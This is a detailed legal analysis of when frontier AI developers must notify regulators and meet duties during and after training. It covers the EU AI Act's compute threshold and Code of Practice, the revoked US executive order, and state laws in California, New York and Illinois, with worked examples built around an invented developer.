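The hardware-based approach calculates compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. The invented developer used this formula to reach its figure of 1.6 × 10^26. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

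The architecture-based approach counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires. During training, the software passes each batch of data forward through the model to make predictions, then backward to calculate corrections. For a large language model of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter helps process every token (fragment of text), the total is roughly C = 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. If the invented model had one trillion parameters and the developer trained it on 26 trillion tokens, this method would also give 1.6 × 10^26.

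The methods start from different facts, so a developer can use one to check the other. The hardware figure depends heavily on utilisation, which is hard to predict. The architecture figure depends on the model's design and the amount of data, which the developer chooses. Neither method discounts low-precision arithmetic, because the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision.

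Deciding which computation to include is harder than the multiplication. As a general rule, the guidelines say a provider should count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Besides pre-training and fine-tuning, this includes generating synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to pick the ten. If the developer builds the model from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights also counts.

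The guidelines list several things that a provider can leave out:

- tests of the model, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- research that improved the model only because people learned something from it, and failed experiments in making synthetic data whose results the developer discarded;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
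- the training of the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

The exclusion for distillation could matter a great deal if a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and sells only a small model trained on the parent's output. The small model's total would include the compute used to generate that output, if the output is not public, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent. The small model could easily stay below 10^25 FLOP and still have much of the parent's ability. Whether the company must notify the Commission of the parent would then depend on whether using the parent in-house counts as placing it on the market.

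### The invented developer's deadline

Suppose a developer's board approves a training plan and reserves the chips on 12 January 2026. The run starts on 1 March and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 6. The deadline for the notice depends on when the developer "knew" that the run would pass that threshold.

| Moment of knowledge | Last day for the notice | State of the run on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January: the board approves the plan | 26 January | Not started; 34 days to go |
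| 28 February: the developer first makes an estimate, on the eve of the run | 14 March | Day 14, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 March: the run crosses the threshold | 20 March | Day 20, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

On the Commission's reading, 26 January is the correct date, more than five weeks before the run crosses the threshold. The Commission wants early estimates because a developer that put off the calculation until the last evening could delay its notice by almost seven weeks. However, a company that has reserved 50,000 chips for 90 days would struggle to convince anyone that it didn't know roughly how much computing the run would use. Two weeks is the maximum, and the developer must notify "without delay", so a company that already has the figure in its board papers has little excuse for taking the full two weeks.

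In January 2026 the Commission could not have fined a developer for missing the notice deadline, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August. According to the guidelines, it then uses fines to enforce the rules against providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". A developer that forgot the notice in January but sent it in July would therefore probably have escaped a fine.

### A run that outgrows its plan

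The same developer also trains a smaller model, using 5,000 accelerators for 40 days. At the same speed and utilisation, this run uses an estimated 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the true figure is 30% higher, the total is about 9 × 10^24, so the developer does not have to give notice. The European Commission still expects a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor its actual and expected use of computation during training and for the rest of the model's life.

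The model turns out better than expected, and on 1 September the company approves and begins 20 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips. This adds 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of about 1.04 × 10^25. The total will cross the threshold on 18 September, but the company could work this out when it approved the extra training. The notice is therefore due within two weeks of that approval, by 15 September.

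A more cautious plan of 15 days would bring the total to only 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the developer also used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to have another of its models write practice problems for the reinforcement learning, that compute would count because the problems are not public, and the total would be just over 10^25. A developer that added up only its training runs would not realise that it owed a notice.

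The EU is more lenient than SB 1047 would have been toward a developer that underestimates its training computation, because a provider that made an honest estimate has two weeks to give notice after learning it was wrong. The Commission also treats all later versions that the same provider makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever their names. Computation can therefore accumulate over years of updates, and one more round of training could move a model already on sale into the systemic-risk class.

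### Arguing that a model does not belong in the class

When it sends its notice, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. In its guidelines, the European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider. The usual argument would be that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If training has not finished, some of the evidence has to be a forecast, such as benchmark results predicted from the performance of smaller models through scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

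The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which is a demanding test. But the Commission's benchmark, the capabilities of "the most advanced models", rises as other companies train better models, so it gets easier to show that a model just above 10^25 is not among the best. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 in 2026 may have a decent case. The invented developer has almost none, because its run is sixteen times the threshold and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds it.

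A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. In assessing this argument, the Commission refuses to consider safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the model itself would still pose the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must hear the provider and give it access to the file. It must also state its reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

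Early drafts of SB 1047 made training depend on a forecast of what the model would be able to do, but the EU lets a provider train while the European Commission is still deciding on an exemption. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that it may consider evidence that becomes available after the notice. A provider whose forecast is wrong loses the exemption, but the error does not make the training illegal.

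### Models that nobody reported

If a provider does not notify, the Commission can classify the model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, it might find out through the AI Office, which monitors the market. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that may belong in the class. Both methods work better for a model that people can use than for one still in training on a private cluster.

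The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP if it judges, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider that should have sent a notice owes the duties from the moment its model met the condition, even if it never sent one. A provider whose model the Commission designates under the annex owes them only from the day it learns of the decision, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

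A provider that fails to notify also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so an investor-funded start-up with almost no sales could be fined up to that amount for not sending a short document.

### Information without permission

The Commission cannot veto a training run that a provider notifies it about. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so the provider can start training on the day it sends the notice, before the Commission replies. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments about classification, the provider has more duties but can still train the model.

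Advance notice gives the Commission time. The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" while a provider is training a model, which is hardly possible if it doesn't know about the run. Since August 2026 it has also had stronger tools. The European Commission's answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these include requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, demands for risk mitigation, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model on the market. It does not list an order to stop a training run, though a sufficiently strict demand for mitigation might affect one.

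Very little is public about the notices companies have sent. In the same answer, the Commission writes that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", and that the AI Office has received information and held compliance talks with providers since 2025. It does not give the number of notices or name the companies that sent them. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. That exception might well cover an unannounced model, because its existence is commercially sensitive.

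An outsider cannot check whether any developer has notified the Commission before starting a training run, which is the main thing the Commission's reading of Article 52 is meant to achieve. CNA's *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* reports that in May 2026 Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the cyber capabilities and risks of Mythos, its model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. The briefing does not show whether Anthropic had sent a notice, or when. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring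 after release. Two weeks later, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### The American attempt

The United States tried to collect similar information before the EU's duties took effect. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

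Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department wrote its own definitions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters.

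In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. Like the EU's notice, the reports would not have been requests for permission, and a company could have started its run before the bureau responded.

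The American plan would have required much more information than the EU notice, whose figure to two significant digits does not cover security or test results. It would also have applied whether or not the company meant to sell the model, so a developer training a model only for its own engineers would have had to report it, and no one would have had to decide whether the model was on a market. The EU rule reaches further in other ways. Its threshold is ten times lower, and its two weeks run from the developer's own plan instead of from a fixed reporting date. Under the quarterly system, a company that approved a run just after one report could have started training before the next was due. The invented developer, for example, had only seven weeks between its board's decision and day 1.

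President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalised its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. Because the scheme was created by executive order, a president could end it alone, whereas changing Article 52 would take new EU legislation. The state laws that followed do not collect the information the order would have. Even the filing New York requires before development covers the company and not the models it plans to train.

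## Placing a model on the EU market

Article 52 of the AI Act puts the duty to notify on a model's "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and places it on the market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. The notice is due months before the model is placed on the market, and a company in the middle of a training run meets only the development part of this definition. Most of the Act's other duties for these models also depend on whether and when the company places them on the market.

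### First supply in the course of business

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

A provider places a model on the EU market only once, when it first supplies the model there. The European Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so releasing an improved version a year later is not a second placing. A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and in the Commission's view the extra time covers the model's whole lifecycle, including later versions. A replacement model from a new pre-training run gets no extra time.

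A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available to customers there, wherever the developer is based. If the hypothetical developer, based in California, releases its model in the United States on 16 September 2026 and opens the service to customers in the EU on 1 December, it places the model on the EU market on 1 December. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU before that date.

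The Act does not define "commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product rules, describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and Pistillo (2026) applies that meaning to the Act in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary. A company's free chatbot easily meets that test. A non-profit can meet it too, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the goods and what it intends.

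### The Commission's nine examples

The European Commission lists nine ways to place a model on the market in its guidelines, and stresses that each case needs its own assessment. A developer places its model on the market when, for the first time in the Union, it does one of the following:

- hands over a copy, by including the model in a software library or package, uploading it to a public repository for download, supplying a physical copy, or copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
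- sells or gives access while keeping the weights, through a cloud computing service or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which other companies' software sends requests to the model;
- builds the model into a product, such as a chatbot on a website or a mobile app in an app store;
- uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights.

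Under the last example, a company's own use of a model could count as placing it on the market, even if no one outside the company can access it.

Some of these routes involve no public launch. A developer that copies its model onto the servers of a bank in Frankfurt, its only customer, has placed the model on the market. Unlike the American state laws, the list also has no exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a European security firm for testing would have to argue that this is not supply for use in the course of a commercial activity. The argument would probably succeed, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

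A developer can also place a model on the market through another company's product. Suppose the hypothetical developer licenses its model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting assistant and sells the assistant in Germany. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market once the assistant is, and the developer is the provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The developer can avoid this by excluding the Union market from the licence "in a clear and unequivocal way". The Canadian company then becomes the provider and would have to publish a summary of the model's training data, even though it didn't train the model.

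The provider need not be the company that trained the model. If a firm pays a contractor to train a model and then sells the model under its own name, the Commission regards the firm as the provider. The contractor could carry out the whole 90-day run with no obligations to the Commission, while the firm would be responsible for it.

### What falls due at launch

Article 53 imposes four duties on providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the models pose systemic risk. The table also includes the authorised representative and the Model Report, a document for systemic-risk models under the Code of Practice.

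| Duty | When the provider owes it | What the provider needs from the training period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | For each model on the market, kept up to date | Records of the training process, data, computation and energy use |
| Information for firms that build on the model | For each model on the market, kept up to date | Test results and knowledge of the model's limits |
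| Public summary of the training content | On placing the model on the market | A record of where the data came from |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law | Throughout the lifecycle | Respect for rights-holders' opt-outs when collecting data |
| Representative in the Union, for providers outside it | Before placing the model on the market | Nothing |
| Model Report, for companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter | Before placing the model on the market, then kept up to date | Results of risk assessments and a history of the model's use |

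According to the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a provider must publish a summary of the model's training content, using the Commission's template, when it places the model on the market. A developer that launches in Europe on 1 December 2026 therefore needs a finished summary that day.

The duties that fall due at launch still affect how a company trains, because a developer that did not measure energy use during training cannot measure it afterwards. The Commission has already dealt with this problem for models that reached the market before August 2025. Their providers do not have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, where they cannot undo past actions, cannot find information about the training data, or could recover it only with a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap. A company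 starting a training run now cannot rely on this exception, since it knew the rules when it collected the data.

EU law lets rights-holders reserve their works from the copying that builds training datasets, and a provider's copyright policy must identify and respect those reservations. A policy adopted at launch would come too late for the data already used in training, so the European Commission expects providers to apply their policy throughout the lifecycle of each relevant model.

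The Code of Practice is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate methods. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and a Model Report applying that framework to one model. Pistillo quotes some of what the report must contain. The signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

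Because the report is due before the model reaches the market, the AI Office may not learn until launch that a company's engineers have been using the model for months. For the hypothetical developer, the report would come more than ten months after the notice of 26 January. The Act requires substantial work between the notice and the report, but no scheduled filing.

### Duties that reach back into the training run

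Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The risks to assess expressly include those that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use.

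Recitals 114 and 115 extend these duties over time. Under Recital 114, providers should continuously assess and mitigate risks, with appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 applies the same idea to cybersecurity. Neither recital defines when a lifecycle begins, so the European Commission's guidelines set its beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, meaning the foundational run on a large amount of data that gives the model its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count.

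The Commission chose a broad definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one on the output of another, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. If each new version were a separate model, a provider would repeatedly have to decide whether its old assessments still applied. Under the Commission's definition, the provider's work before and after launch is part of one lifecycle, and assessment continues throughout. The Commission expects some measures to be ongoing, and more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions", which presumably include the launch.

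The starting point fits poorly with another part of the guidelines, where the Commission says that a provider owes the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model meets the condition for the class. The hypothetical developer's lifecycle starts on 1 March, but the run doesn't pass 10^25 FLOP until 6 March. The five-day gap is unlikely to lead to litigation, because the partly trained model can do very little.

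The gap is much wider for a model that begins below the threshold. The same developer's smaller model passes 10^25 during extra reinforcement learning in September, long after its pre-training run. Together, the two statements probably mean that the developer owes the duties from September and must then assess the whole model, including risks that arose earlier. It could hardly have owed the assessment in spring, when the model was not yet in the class that requires one. A developer that might take a model over the threshold would still do well to secure the weights from the start, because it cannot recover a stolen copy later.

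The Code turns the general duty into a decision that the developer has to keep making. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it. Measure 1.2 requires assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, and under Measure 4.2 signatories "only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

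Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code. On day 60 it tests a saved copy of the model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Before finishing the run, the developer has to apply its criteria for acceptable risk to the model as it stands and as it is likely to become. It might conclude that the risk is acceptable while the weights stay on a well-defended cluster, or it might tighten security, remove some data from the remaining training, or stop the run.

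This comes closer to a ban on dangerous training than anything in the enrolled version of SB 1047, which prohibited use and release but not training. It also avoids much of the difficulty with SB 1047's spring draft, which made developers judge a model before it existed, because the developer decides repeatedly and has a better model to test each time. Its weakness is that each signatory sets its own criteria, so a company with lax criteria can proceed where a careful one would stop. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That limits how crude the testing can be but does not set a level of acceptable risk.

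The Commission supervises companies that have signed the Code mainly by checking whether they keep to it, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory that carried on training despite an unacceptable risk would break a voluntary commitment. The Commission could also treat this as evidence that the company had failed to mitigate risk under Article 55, but only if Article 55 applied to the company during training.

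### Is a developer a provider during training?

Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" regarding AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Training a model is a development activity. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers "placing" them on the market. According to Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once the models are on the market.

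Article 52 requires a notice when a provider knows that a model *will* meet the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from development. On 1 April 2026, the hypothetical developer's training run has used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is not yet on any market. It is unclear whether the developer counts as a provider at that point, and so whether anyone owes these duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ*, a set of answers about its guidelines, describes a provider under Article 3(3) as someone who both develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The grammar might also allow a broader reading, in which "and places it on the market" applies only to someone who has a model developed by others, so anyone who develops a model is a provider from the start. Even on that reading, Article 2(1) would confine the Act to providers that place models on the market. There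 are three main ways to fit the provisions together.

**The duties bind only if the developer later markets the model.** On this reading, the developer has no enforceable duties on 1 April. When it opens the service to Europeans on 1 December, it becomes a provider, and the Commission can then ask whether it sent its notice on time, assessed the risks and protected the weights during training.

This reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) and the definition of a provider. Even if the duties cover only what happens after launch, the phrases about the future and about development still have some meaning, because a company can keep training a model that is already on the market and, as a provider, foresee that it will cross the threshold. However, the reasons Recital 112 gives for early notice concern models that have not reached the market. The AI Office would also have no time to prepare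 if nobody could demand notice until launch.

**The duties bind from the moment the developer intends to market the model.** On this reading, the developer counts as a provider during training because it means to become one. The main support is the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, published before the guidelines. The Commission first quotes Article 2(8) as a general rule, then says that certain obligations "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market but not yet on it. Its examples are the notice, the documentation of training and testing, and the assessment of systemic risk.

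A test based on the developer's intention explains the early duties without extending them to every research project. But neither Article 2(8) nor the definition of a provider mentions intention. Intentions are also hard to prove, and they can easily change. A developer might decide whether to sell a model only after training it and seeing the test results. Board papers, investor pitches and contracts with European customers would show what most companies intended, though a company that expected a dispute could be careful about what it wrote down.

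The duties apply throughout development, whatever the developer plans to do with the model. Article 55 mentions development without qualification, and a thief can steal an unfinished model whether or not its owner planned to sell it. The Code's safety chapter also covers measures taken during development, before a model reaches the market, and Measure 4.2 applies to use as well as to sale. The Commission's earlier answers on when a model inside a company's own system counts as being on the market hint at the same reading, because they exclude systemic-risk models from the exemption for purely internal processes.

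This reading leaves Article 2(8) with little effect for the largest models, and the recitals about the lifecycle cannot solve that problem. Pistillo cites a line of judgments from the EU's Court of Justice under which a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot depart from its provisions. The same rule weakens opposing arguments based on Recital 97. A voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope either. A company that trains in Texas and does not plan to supply anyone in Europe would also have no obvious connection to the EU.

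The three readings give different answers about what a developer owes while training is under way:

| The developer's plan, and what it does | Only if later marketed | From intention | All along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans an EU launch and carries it out | Yes, but enforceable only after launch | Yes | Yes |
| Plans an EU launch and abandons it in June | No | Yes, at least until June | Yes |
| Plans no EU launch, then changes its mind in October | Yes, judged in hindsight | From October | Yes |
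| Never plans or makes an EU launch | No | No | Yes |

The first two readings both have problems in the case of the developer that changes its mind in October. If the obligations depend on later marketing, the developer has to show in December that it assessed the risks of a training run in March, when it had no reason to think that the Act applied. If they depend on intention, the developer breached no obligations during training, and the Commission has to accept its claim that it first considered selling in Europe in October.

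The European Commission's position in its guidelines is closest to the intention reading. In August 2025 it called for notices of models trained "with a view to placing" them on the market, and in its later FAQ it likewise asks for notice of models "to be placed on the EU market". The guidelines do not mention Article 2(8), although the Commission had promised in earlier answers to clarify the development phase further. They also contain no rule for a company that has not decided whether to place its model on the market, or one that drops its plan to do so partway through a training run.

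Of the three readings, the intention reading best fits the purpose of the notice, though it is the furthest from the wording of the definitions. A court that took the text literally could prefer the first reading. After going through the provisions, Pistillo still found it unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all of planning, experiments, pre-training and post-training, or only some of them.

No court appears to have ruled on the question, and a case may take years to arrive. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report on guidance from 2026, says the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies and expects to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue produces no decision for a company to challenge. Large developers that sell to Europeans also have little reason to dispute their status during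 training, because they will be providers by launch on any of the three readings. The question would matter most to a developer that had trained a very large model, told nobody, and claimed it never meant to sell the model in the EU.

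## Release as the trigger in American states, China and South Korea

California's SB 53 covers a company from the start of a large enough training run and ties only the transparency report to release, so it avoids the EU's uncertainty over who counts as a "provider" during training. New York and Illinois use the same structure. China and South Korea tie their rules to supplying a service or a system to others.

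### Who counts as a frontier developer in California

Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must meet two conditions besides training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which are models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law, however much computation its training used.

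The company must also have done the computing itself. If a small firm downloads a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it, the result meets the definition of a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But the firm is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so it seems to have no obligations, even if the fine-tuning is extensive. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning on a large enough scale.

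SB 53 is better read as treating a model as a frontier model from the start of its training run, though the drafting is awkward. Its definition of the developer refers to starting to train a frontier model, which makes no sense unless a model can count as one from the beginning. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. On a strict reading, the invented developer's model does not become one until day 58, and duties that concern "frontier models" would start only then.

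### One customer is enough

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", with no requirement for payment, public access or a minimum number of users. A developer that gives only one law firm access, under a confidentiality agreement, has therefore deployed its model and must publish a transparency report.

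The exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" protects outside testing, because a developer might not hire an evaluator if it had to publish a report before the evaluator could begin work. The exception also covers contractors who help build the model, such as a firm that grades its answers during reinforcement learning.

The word "primary" leaves room for argument about early-access programmes, in which selected customers use a model for real work and send back comments. Both sides would probably call the comments evaluation, but if the customers are paying, or are using the model to serve their own clients, it is hard to describe evaluation as their main purpose.

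SB 53 also leaves open whether another company in the same corporate group is a third party. It defines an "affiliate" as a company under common control, but uses the term only to add up revenue. If a subsidiary trains a model and its parent builds the model into the group's internal software, the parent is a separate legal person, which suggests a deployment. The group would argue that the model never left the business. The question matters because several leading developers belong to larger corporate groups.

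### What a developer must publish at release

Every frontier developer's transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and general restrictions on use, if any. Most companies already publish this information on a product page.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can publish this in the "system card" that many developers already issue with a new model. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can.

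A developer can publish the report at the same moment customers get access, so nobody outside the company has time to act on it before release. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable.

A new report is due when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but SB 53 does not define the phrase. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough, while a smaller frontier developer has no such framework and has to guess. A company that adds tools, longer memory and another round of reinforcement learning every few weeks could reasonably argue that no single update was substantial, even if the model at the end of the year could do far more than the one described in its report.

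### The framework, with or without a release

A large frontier developer's published framework must cover all its frontier models, including any that it never releases. SB 53 lists ten subjects. Among other things, the developer has to describe how it:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- reduces those risks and uses third parties to check the results;
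- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages risks from its own use of its models.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, if the developer could foresee that it would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A framework that considers only what customers might do would therefore be incomplete.

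SB 53 requires the developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". This requirement does not cover the decision to start or continue a training run. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed with development. A Californian developer could make the same commitment in its framework, but it does not have to.

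### The invented developer under SB 53

The hypothetical developer follows the same dates as before, with two additions. On 28 July 2026 it gives a security firm access for testing, and on 17 August it gives a consultancy access for work with the consultancy's clients.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Duties of any frontier developer | Additional duties if 2025 revenue exceeded $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
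| 12 January | Board approves the plan | None | None |
| 1 March (day 1) | Training starts | Coverage begins, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Framework published and in operation |
| 27 April (day 58) | Run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 28 June (day 120) | Engineers start using the model | Nothing new | Framework applies to extensive internal use |
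| 28 July (day 150) | Security firm starts testing | None, under the exception | None, under the exception |
| 17 August (day 170) | Consultancy gets access | Transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments in the report |
| 16 September (day 200) | Public release | New report only if the developer has substantially modified the model | The same, with new summaries |
| 1 December | Launch in the EU | Nothing new | Nothing new |

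The report is due 30 days before the public can use the model, because the consultancy is a third party and is not evaluating it. A developer that times the report to the public launch would miss the deadline. A smaller developer that missed it would not be fined under SB 53, whose civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The EU's two-week period for giving notice begins on 12 January, but nothing is due that day. For a large developer, 1 March is the more demanding date. SB 53 has no grace period for a company that has just become a large frontier developer, so its wording requires the framework to be online on the day the first training run starts.

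The $500 million test is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status can also change without any change to its model. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026 could leave the risk summaries out of its August 2026 report. On 1 January 2027 it would become a large frontier developer and owe a framework.

### New York and its abandoned ban

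The replacement text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it uses the same definitions of frontier developer and deployment, makes the same exception for evaluators, and requires the same report at release. The framework covers the same ten subjects, but a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them.

New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company trains a model in Texas and nobody works on it in New York, the act doesn't apply until the company or a customer deploys or operates the model in New York. For that company, release in New York triggers the whole act, not just the report. SB 53 has no such territorial clause.

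Unlike its Californian counterparts, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring additional reports or publications from developers. The act doesn't limit these to released models, so New York could make some duties apply earlier without passing a new law.

By contrast, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, also from the New York State Senate, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model doing, without meaningful human intervention, something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before deployment the developer also had to put in place a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards,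 publish the protocol and record its tests.

The original definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban would therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model for its internal coding.

The same version had much less effect during training. It defined a "large developer" as a person who *had trained* at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computation for such models, so it did not cover a company still training its first such model, even though the act's title referred to "training and use".

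The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences between the New York bill and California's SB 53. Under changes agreed with the governor, the legislature repealed the whole article and replaced it with text modelled on California's, which contains no ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, with a revenue test replacing the old compute test. A developer with little revenue therefore avoids most of the duties even if it spends heavily on training, while a high-revenue company is covered as soon as it starts its first large run.

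On a literal reading, New York's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous frontier models may have been in force for eight days in March 2026. The original act was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The governor did not sign the replacement until 27 March, and it set a new effective date of January 2027.

The amendment widened one part of the law. The original text held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amendment removed this language. New York's definition of catastrophic risk now matches California's, so developers must consider more kinds of risk, but they may release a model whatever they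 find unless their own framework forbids it.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. This should make it easier to compare claims across companies.

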